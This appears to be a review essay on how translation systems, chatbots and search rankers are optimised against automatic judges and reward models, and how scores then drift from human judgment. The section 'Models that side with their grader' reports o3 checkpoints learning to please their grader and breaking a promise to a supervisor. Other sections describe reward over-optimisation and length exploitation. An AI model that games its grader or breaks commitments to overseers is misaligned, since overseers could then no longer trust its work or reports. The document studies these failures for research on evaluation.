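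Individual judgments of this sort are noisy and not especially accurate. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had ten professional annotators each grade the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten grades of a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points out of 100. On average, an annotator agreed with a panel of experts about which of two translations was better only 54.7 per cent of the time. The team's LLM judge agreed with the panel 59.9 per cent of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators did. Human evaluation is still a sounder standard than a metric, because its errors have little connection with how teams build their systems and because they shrink when averaged over thousands of passages.

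The same paper reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics. The scores are averaged over eight language pairs and measure each metric's agreement with people about which systems are better, where 1 is again perfect.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted as a judge | No | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a judge | No | 0.920 |
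| chrF | Yes | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi22 | No | 0.724 |

xCOMET-XXL, the metric in Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward, ranked the 2026 systems less accurately than chrF, a simple overlap metric. The learned metrics may have suffered because so many systems now descend from models tuned to them. But the 2026 test also added instructions about tone, terminology and file formats, which older metrics never take into account, so tuning may not be the main reason.

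WMT also encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, and left many language pairs without any human reference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents an automatic evaluator that ranked the entries in 21 language pairs. It ranked the corrected machine translations first or second wherever they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people had written from scratch. Correction may produce better text, since two translators have in effect worked on it. An automatic evaluator may also prefer text that began as machine output. FACET's developers left the question to the human judges.

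### Language models as the new target

Language models were the most accurate automatic judges in 2026, and teams were already optimising for them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that chooses among its candidate translations in a round robin, with a language model voting on each pair. Its developers, at the University of Amsterdam, report that this method agrees with human judgments much better than the usual selection by metrics.

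Cohere went further and used an LLM judge as a reward. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, trained their model in five steps and measured the result of each with GEMBA-ESA on the 2025 test. The fourth step, reinforcement learning on the judge's grades, made translations more complete and accurate in some languages but worse in a few with little training data, so the average barely changed, from 80.1 to 80.0. Cohere attributes the losses to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short fifth step reversed them and raised the score to 81.8. The lead author discloses that he also helps to organise the WMT contest.

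Cohere had also used GEMBA-ESA to choose much of the training data, so these scores have the same problem as Shy-hunyuan-MT's. On the 2026 test, GEMBA scored the new model 7.1 points above Command A+, a general model with the same foundation (83.6 against 76.5). On an older test scored with xCOMET-XL, the new model was 0.4 points lower (80.6 against 81.0). Shy-hunyuan-MT had done better with learned metrics than with language models, and Cohere's model did the opposite. Each system did best with the kind of evaluator that had helped to train it. The different tests may explain part of Cohere's gap, and GEMBA deserves more weight because language models agree better with people. But neither point shows how much of the 7.1-point lead human judges would confirm.

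Tencent made a similar change. For Hy-MT3, the successor to its earlier translation models, it reports mainly scores from TransRubric, an LLM judge that it built itself to measure progress and guide development. TransRubric averages the grades of two language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model also appears among the translators in Tencent's comparison, and when allowed to reason before answering, it comes first overall:

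| Translator, with reasoning | TransRubric | GEMBA, with an OpenAI model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

With a different judge, DeepSeek's lead of almost two points disappears and the order of the four reverses. The reversal means little because the GEMBA scores are so close together, and DeepSeek also scored near the top under GEMBA on the WMT26 texts alone. But the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured would produce this pattern, a two-point lead that exists only when DeepSeek is one of the judges.

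## Reward models and the learned "gold" standard used to test them

The translation teams at WMT mostly used existing metrics as rewards. Chatbot developers usually train a new one, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A reward model needs no reference text. People can find its mistakes by reading the resulting outputs, but researchers who study those mistakes have mostly used a larger reward model instead of people.

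### Learning from pairs

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the website Reddit. Paid labellers saw two summaries of a post and chose the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a network to give a score r(x, y) to any summary *y* of a post *x*. The method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula in which the chance that someone prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If y_w is the summary the labeller chose and y_l the other one, training minimises

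−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all the pairs. Here σ, the same function as in CPO, gives the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the first summary a 73 per cent chance. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeller did choose it and 1.31 if not.

The model that writes the summaries starts out with ordinary training on human ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to raise

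R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the summary and π₀ the probability that it gave at the start. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is 0.05, a summary that has become 20 times more probable loses 0.05 × log 20, or 0.15. The penalty keeps the summaries varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned. The average of the log ratio over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved the model.

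Labellers preferred the resulting summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the improvement came from the new summaries being longer, but adjusting for this lowered the preference by only about five points.

The reward model also stayed useful after the summaries improved. The table shows how often ROUGE, the larger reward model and a second labeller agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries by the same model was better.

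| Judge | Summaries before reinforcement learning | Summaries after it |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |

The new summaries were harder to tell apart, even for people. The reward model still did about as well as a second labeller, while ROUGE did no better than chance.

### Over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise against their reward model. They trained several summarisers against an earlier version of it, each with a different value of β, and had labellers compare the results with the human summaries. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation. As optimisation increased, their preference fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

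The paper prints eight summaries by a model that had drifted to a KL divergence of about 250. One post is about a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge. Its summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "pls halp". All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", whatever the subject. They still convey roughly what each post is about, unlike the hotel reviews that BLEURT rewarded.

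The pleas for help may reflect a quirk of the reward model. In a separate test on posts from a forum where people don't ask for advice, a later version with 1.3 billion parameters gave human-written summaries a higher score 66 per cent of the time when "What should I do?" was added. A version with 6.7 billion parameters did so about 26 per cent of the time.

These human ratings are direct evidence that optimising against a reward model can first improve the generated text and then make it worse. But they cover only one reward model and one task. Finding how the turning point depends on the reward model's size or training data would require human ratings at many settings.

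### A large model in place of the raters

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also at OpenAI, avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human choices, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

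They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from the number of candidates alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The average gold score, counted from the starting model's average, closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the drift penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

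The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when d = 2.5.

| Candidates | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

Here a developer gets most of the benefit from the first 100 candidates and loses little by going far past the peak. The gold score would fall back to the starting model's level only when *d* reached 5, which takes about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. It also needs much more KL divergence for the same gain, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at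 a higher gold score.

### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The drift penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

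Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a more exact rule for the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

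If log M is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Real reward models generalise to new answers, but the highest gold score each proxy reached still fitted the rule well. The fit was only slightly worse when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a rule based on log M instead of its square root fitted almost as well.

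### What the gold score measures

The gold model is a learned metric too, and it can be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* prints the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it selected "A sponge", the correct answer, which has a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

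One riddle is little evidence about averages over many questions, but it illustrates that the curves measure how far optimised answers depart from what one particular network scores highly. If that network scores something too highly that people dislike, the proxy can learn the same mistake from that network's labels, and answers that exploit it will raise both scores.

The design is still a good controlled experiment. A proxy learns to imitate the gold model from a limited number of its choices, much as a real reward model learns to imitate people. Because the researchers knew the gold standard exactly, they could show that over-optimising an imitation eventually lowers the true score even when the labels contain no noise or disagreement.

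A developer can't use the curves to predict when people would start to object. The gold model always labels the same pair in the same way, and it has the same basic architecture as the proxies, which probably makes it easier to imitate than a group of people. Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed only 73 per cent of the time. Their human ratings support the general rise and fall, but not the values of α and β, which come from a different experiment. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" identifies the gap between labels and what people actually want as its main limitation, and adds that errors shared between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real training.

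A later paper, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), cites the experiment as evidence that quality "measured by gold-label human preference" declines, but a model supplied both the labels and the scores.

Many follow-up studies also used models as the standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the proxy several times on fresh labels from a gold model, which reduced overoptimization but brought little further benefit after three rounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) noted that nearly all earlier work was synthetic, but it too used a model, GPT-4o, in place of people.

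### Heavy-tailed errors

The fall in the gold score needs an explanation, because true quality never falls in the best-of-100 model, where errors are independent and normal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether very large errors could cause the fall, and whether the drift penalty would protect against them.

Suppose a reward model's average score is 0, but it mistakenly gives one output in 100 million a score of 10,000. Training that makes such outputs appear once in 10,000 times raises the average score by about 1. The KL divergence is only about 0.0008, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two candidates, so the penalty is very small. Most readers wouldn't notice the change, since 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as good or bad as before. If even rarer outputs have even larger errors, the same gain requires even less divergence. Kwa and colleagues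 prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough, the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and quality doesn't improve.

They then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and, for one of the models, searching for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best text from the search scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by about 0.02. A better search might still find more extreme scores.

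The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality can rise without limit as the drift penalty is weakened. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the falling gold score, unless OpenAI's reward models differed from the ones tested. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score falls because the largest errors tend to occur on bad outputs, such as the summaries full of "pls halp". If so, the drift penalty alone can't explain why reward models succeed in practice.

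### Back to human ratings

A few recent studies have returned to human ratings. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) aims to predict, before any optimisation, how much human ratings will rise as a developer optimises a given metric. It bases the prediction on several people's ratings of the same items and tests it against held-out ratings. Human judgment thus replaces the gold model used in the scaling-law experiments. However, the method applies to small departures from the starting model, and the damage that labellers saw in the Reddit summaries came after a large one.

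*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, using both language models and people as judges. The judges were not told which version had produced each answer.

| Judges | New model better | Tie | Old model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority of human annotators | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

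People saw fewer differences than the language-model judges did, but when they chose, they favoured the new model about 85 per cent of the time, close to the judges' 83 per cent. The judges were therefore right about the direction of the change. However, the annotators weren't experts and the comparison was small. It also covered only one amount of training, so we can't tell from it whether a peak came before or after that point.

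### Models that side with their grader

In all these experiments, training made high-scoring text more probable without the model needing to know what was scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also come to act on what they have learned about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work.

A model trying to please its grader usually behaves like one trying to do what its developers want. To separate the two, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. If the copies then differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is giving the grader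 more weight than its developers.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" |
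|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others, and the results come from models without the safety training that a released model would get.

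Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please users, graders or leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training and its existing lean towards the grader.

The o3 result matters for evaluation because the usual precaution, grading with a second metric, assumes that the output wasn't written with that metric in mind. A model that works out what each grader rewards can adapt to a new one without further training, and may do well on a test of honesty because it expects honesty to score well there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this behaviour out of its curves, on the grounds that the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward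 model deliberately. It warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were.

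## Search engines judged by language-model relevance labels

Search researchers have also begun to replace human judges with language models. A search system mainly returns a ranked list of existing documents. The language model grades each document's relevance, and those grades determine which list counts as perfect. A developer who can run the same model can therefore produce the perfect list directly.

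### How TREC tests a search system

The US standards agency NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) every year since the early 1990s. For a typical task, NIST supplies a fixed set of documents and a list of topics, each describing something a person wants to find out. The participants' systems return a ranked list of documents for each topic.

Even the first collections had at least 500,000 documents, far too many to grade for every topic, so NIST pools the top documents from many of the submitted lists, and human assessors grade only those. Soboroff and Awad (2026) explain in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, and that scoring usually treats documents outside the pool as irrelevant. A new system can therefore lose credit for a good document that no earlier system found. In one early collection, giving a system credit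 for the relevant documents that it alone had found raised its score by only 0.5 per cent on average and at most 3.5 per cent. Pools that are shallow relative to the collection are less reliable.

A common score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It starts by adding up the grades in the list, with less weight for lower positions:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the grade of the document in position *i*. A document with grade 3 adds 3 points in first position, 1.89 in second and 1.29 in fourth. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, so a perfect list scores 1.

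### UMBRELA

Assessing one TREC task usually takes about six contractors two to four weeks. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, replaced them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. UMBRELA is an open copy of a method that Microsoft developed for its search engine, Bing. Its prompt contains a query and one passage, and asks the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy it is. The model then gives one of four grades:

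- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material
- 3: it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer

Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA, a language-model grader, to regrade passages from the TREC contests of 2019 to 2023. Its agreement with the assessors on single passages was modest, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It gave the same grade to only about 30 per cent of the passages that assessors had graded 2. Some disagreements were due to assessor errors. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor had given the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag, and UMBRELA gave it 0.

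The rankings of systems agreed much better. Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders).

When systems were scored by nDCG over the first ten results, Kendall's τ was between 0.87 and 0.94. A τ of 0.90 means the rankings disagree about one pair of systems in 20. Averaging a system's score over dozens of queries partly cancels out errors on single passages, as long as those errors don't favour particular systems.

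### Agreement with searchers at Bing

TREC's assessors grade documents for topics they usually invented themselves, so their labels can't show how well a model predicts what ordinary searchers want. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) uses more direct evidence, ratings collected at Microsoft from people who had just done the search themselves. These ratings gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had rated one above the other. The researchers measured how often different labellers ranked the pairs in the same order as the searcher.

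| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

This is good evidence that a language model can predict searchers' preferences better than people who are paid to guess them. But Microsoft had used the searchers' ratings to choose the model and the prompt, and the prompt matters a great deal. On an older TREC collection, the kappa between GPT-4 and the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Paraphrases of the best prompt gave kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, compared with 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors on another collection. A developer without human labels couldn't tell which wording gave reliable labels.

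Bing also trained part of its ranking system on the model's labels, which Thomas and colleagues say produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in one step. They warn that optimising towards such labels risks fitting the model's quirks, though they had seen no sign of this. Bing kept two outside checks: the searchers' own ratings and a weekly sample that trained assessors relabelled.

### The labeller as the ideal system

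Ian Soboroff, who helps run TREC, argued in a 2024 workshop keynote against replacing human relevance judges with language models. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) observes that deciding whether a document is relevant is exactly what a search system does. If a model grades every document and a program sorts them by grade, the result is a search system. When the same grades serve as the answer key, that system gets a perfect score. A better system would have to disagree with the key somewhere, and the scoring would count the disagreement as a mistake. No system can therefore score higher than the labeller, the same ceiling that Deutsch and colleagues described for reference-free text metrics.

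*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used models built to reorder search results as relevance judges on TREC data. It found that most of what researchers knew about these models as rankers also held for them as judges.

The effect appears in an invented example with five documents, where the labeller overrates a spam page that repeats the query's words. Soboroff mentions a study in which language models, too, often accepted irrelevant passages that contained words from the query.

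| Document | Person's grade | Labeller's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A: full answer in different words | 3 | 2 |
| B: partial answer | 2 | 1 |
| C: related, but no answer | 1 | 0 |
| D: spam full of the query's words | 0 | 3 |
| E: unrelated | 0 | 0 |

A ranker that copies the labeller puts D first. A ranker that people would prefer returns A, B, C, D and E, which the labeller grades 2, 1, 0, 3 and 0. Its DCG is 2 + 0.63 + 0 + 1.29 + 0 = 3.92. The best possible DCG with the labeller's grades is 3 + 1.26 + 0.50 = 4.76, so the second ranker's nDCG is 3.92/4.76, or 0.82.

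| Ranker | Order | nDCG from the labeller | nDCG from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labeller | D A B C E | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Preferred by people | A B C D E | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Weak ranker | E C B A D | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The labeller puts two of the three pairs of rankers in the right order but picks the wrong winner.

Soboroff accepts that human labels also impose a ceiling. A system that did better than the assessor would lose points for it, and he regards "super-human" scores on such tests as measurement error. The practical difference, as with human translations, is that a developer can run GPT-4o while building a ranking but can't consult the TREC assessor.

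He also predicts that a newer, better model will score worse than the older one that wrote the labels. This holds when the two are compared directly, because the older model scores 1.00 by construction. But the newer model may still rank correctly against other systems, just as the preferred ranker above still beats the weak one. Human assessors' labels are imperfect too, yet Ellen Voorhees showed in 1998 that replacing one assessor's labels with another's hardly changed the ranking of systems. As with pseudo-references, the ranking is distorted when only some systems share the labeller's mistakes.

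An answer key can also penalise the best systems for being unusual. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues tried labelling documents from the pool as relevant at random, and the best systems ranked among the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random labels had in effect rewarded systems for retrieving the same documents as most other systems. The best systems scored badly because they find relevant documents that others miss.

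Soboroff allows an exception for a labeller that has more information about relevance than the systems it grades, for example because its developers trained it on human labels for the same topics. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) takes this approach by training judges on the human labels for each topic.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considered another possible defence, that the labelling model might be too expensive to run as a search engine. It notes that this defence fails if a developer uses the labeller only to rerank a few documents. That is now a common design. For example, one system in NIST's list of entries for 2025 merged the results of four cheaper searches and used GPT-4.1-mini for the final ranking.

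### A submission built on the judge

In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems find passages and write answers from them, UMBRELA and human assessors both labelled the relevance of passages retrieved by 75 systems. The system rankings from the two sets of labels had a τ of 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones.

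Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, partly because of a system that Clarke's team had entered to exploit the judge. The system, uwc1, collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 ordinary searches. GPT-4o graded them all, and a language model then compared the best ones in pairs. The team's grading prompt differed from UMBRELA's, but UMBRELA also used GPT-4o. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

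The same team's second entry, uwc2, reranked the organisers' baseline results with a language model. Reranking raised the baseline from seventh to third by UMBRELA's labels and from ninth to fourth by human labels, so using a judge inside a system can really improve its results.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing this by reranking every system's results by UMBRELA's labels. They scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's labels and the human labels. The table gives τ between the two rankings of systems. "Top" systems are those ranked highest by the human labels.

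| Systems compared | As submitted | All reranked with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Reranking consistently improved scores under the human labels too. But after reranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human ones. A developer who saw only the UMBRELA scores would think the search problem was almost solved.

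The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the negative τ. Five systems make only ten pairs, and a τ of −0.40 means that UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered seven of those pairs differently. Only 27 queries had human labels, and reranking with the same model had made the systems much more alike. A second group of assessors might also have ordered such similar systems differently from the first, but Clarke and Dietz don't compare UMBRELA with a second group. The same kind of disagreement could explain the low agreement among the top 20 systems as submitted. That low agreement still means that UMBRELA's labels couldn't reliably show which of two leading systems people would prefer, which researchers usually need to know to claim an advance.

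### How a high τ can hide the failure

As with GPT-5.5 and the pseudo-references, one misplaced system barely changes the overall agreement. If two rankings of 75 systems agreed except that one system moved from 28th to fifth, only 23 of the 2,775 pairs would change order, and τ would fall from 1 to 0.983. An organiser who looked only at τ would not notice that uwc1 was misplaced.

Most pairs are also easy to rank. Clarke and Dietz point out that some entries were much worse than the rest, so almost any sensible labels would put them near the bottom. These pairs raise τ but don't test whether the labels can rank the top entries, whose scores are so close that small errors can reverse their order.

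A validation also covers only the systems that took part, and few of the 2024 entries used language models as judges. Clarke and Dietz cite experiments in which language-model judges clearly favoured rankers that also used language models. Dietz has since argued that comparing a judge with human labels validates it only for systems like those in the comparison. As more developers build judges into their systems, the validation stops applying, even though the judge hasn't changed.

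### Safeguards and TREC's practice since 2024

In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz accepts language-model judges as a way to save money but not as a permanent replacement for people. Dietz recommends that organisers check the judge again in each round of evaluation, using fresh human labels on that round's systems. They should also use material that a language model can't reconstruct from the query, such as human-written lists of the facts a good answer must contain, and test in advance how the judge performs on the kinds of system likely to appear next.

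Combining human and model judgments has its own difficulties. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, the data page for that contest, lists several methods for making the human labels. In some, assessors never saw passages that UMBRELA had graded 0. This saves work, but assessors can't correct a wrong 0 if they never see the passage. In several of these methods, the organisers also told assessors UMBRELA's grades for the passages they did see. Soboroff warns more generally that people tend to trust a computer's suggestions more than they should.

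Soboroff and Awad explain that TREC again had human assessors grade passages for relevance in 2025, rather than handing the labelling over to UMBRELA. The assessors also wrote short statements of what a good answer should contain and matched them to the systems' answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 150 submissions. Language models could compete as labellers in a separate experimental task. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* record that the organisers entered a majority vote among variants of UMBRELA, though such closely related judges probably share many mistakes.

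For 2026, NIST gave automatic judging its own track, TREC Auto-Judge. Teams receive other tracks' submissions with the names removed and predict a score for each system. Under the track's proposal, the organisers compare these predictions with the host track's official human judgments, using both the ranking of systems and the grades of individual reports. Soboroff and Awad justify keeping human labels as the standard by saying that "evaluation requires human understanding and judgment". Removing names won't stop a judge from favouring systems built on the same model, so to catch another case like uwc1, the organisers would need to compare the rankings separately for those systems and for the top-ranked ones.

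## Chatbot leaderboards judged by a language model

Many developers grade chatbots with LLM judges instead of reference answers because requests for advice, recipes and drafts of letters have no single correct answer. On a chatbot leaderboard, the judge has often written some of the answers it grades, whereas a search judge grades documents that other people wrote.

### AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard with 805 fixed instructions, typical of what visitors typed into an early public chatbot. In version 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote one answer to each instruction, and these answers are the baseline. A new chatbot answers the same instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It compares each new answer with the baseline answer, shown in random order, and gives the probability that the new one is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage.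 If the judge gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on three instructions, the win rate is 50%.

The same model therefore writes the baseline answers and judges other systems against them. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 by definition, because its answers are compared with themselves. This evaluation is less circular than the one in search, where no system could outscore the labeller, because the judge can prefer another system's answer to its own and give that system a win rate above 50. The effective standard is whatever answer the judge would rate highest, and the baseline answers are only a fixed point for comparison. Even a system that gave the same uninformative answer to every prompt could score highly.

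### Longer answers

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much one line in the prompt could change the win rate. They asked several chatbots to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. The table also gives the win rates after their correction for length.

| Chatbot | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
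|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo easily beat its own baseline answers when asked for more detail and lost badly to them when asked to be brief. AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference much further than they probably could have exploited people's.

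The correction starts from a statistical model of the judge's verdicts:

P(new answer wins) = σ(a + φ tanh(d) + c)

σ is the same function as in CPO, *a* is the chatbot's advantage over the baseline, and *c* adjusts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The length difference *d* is measured in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference for that chatbot. The function tanh levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

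Suppose a chatbot has *a* = −0.8, φ = 1 and *c* = 0, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its win rate with the judge is σ(−0.8 + 0.76), or 49%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to σ(−0.8), or 31%.

One version of the Mistral model on the leaderboard returned the best of 16 candidate answers, and its answers averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0% after the correction for length. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Openly available models trained on human or machine preferences fell the most, and Dubois and colleagues note that this would be consistent with developers having exploited the length bias.

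The correction works less well for Claude 2.1. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 still scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at its ordinary length (30.3 against 30.2). Some of the gain from asking for detail may be real, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

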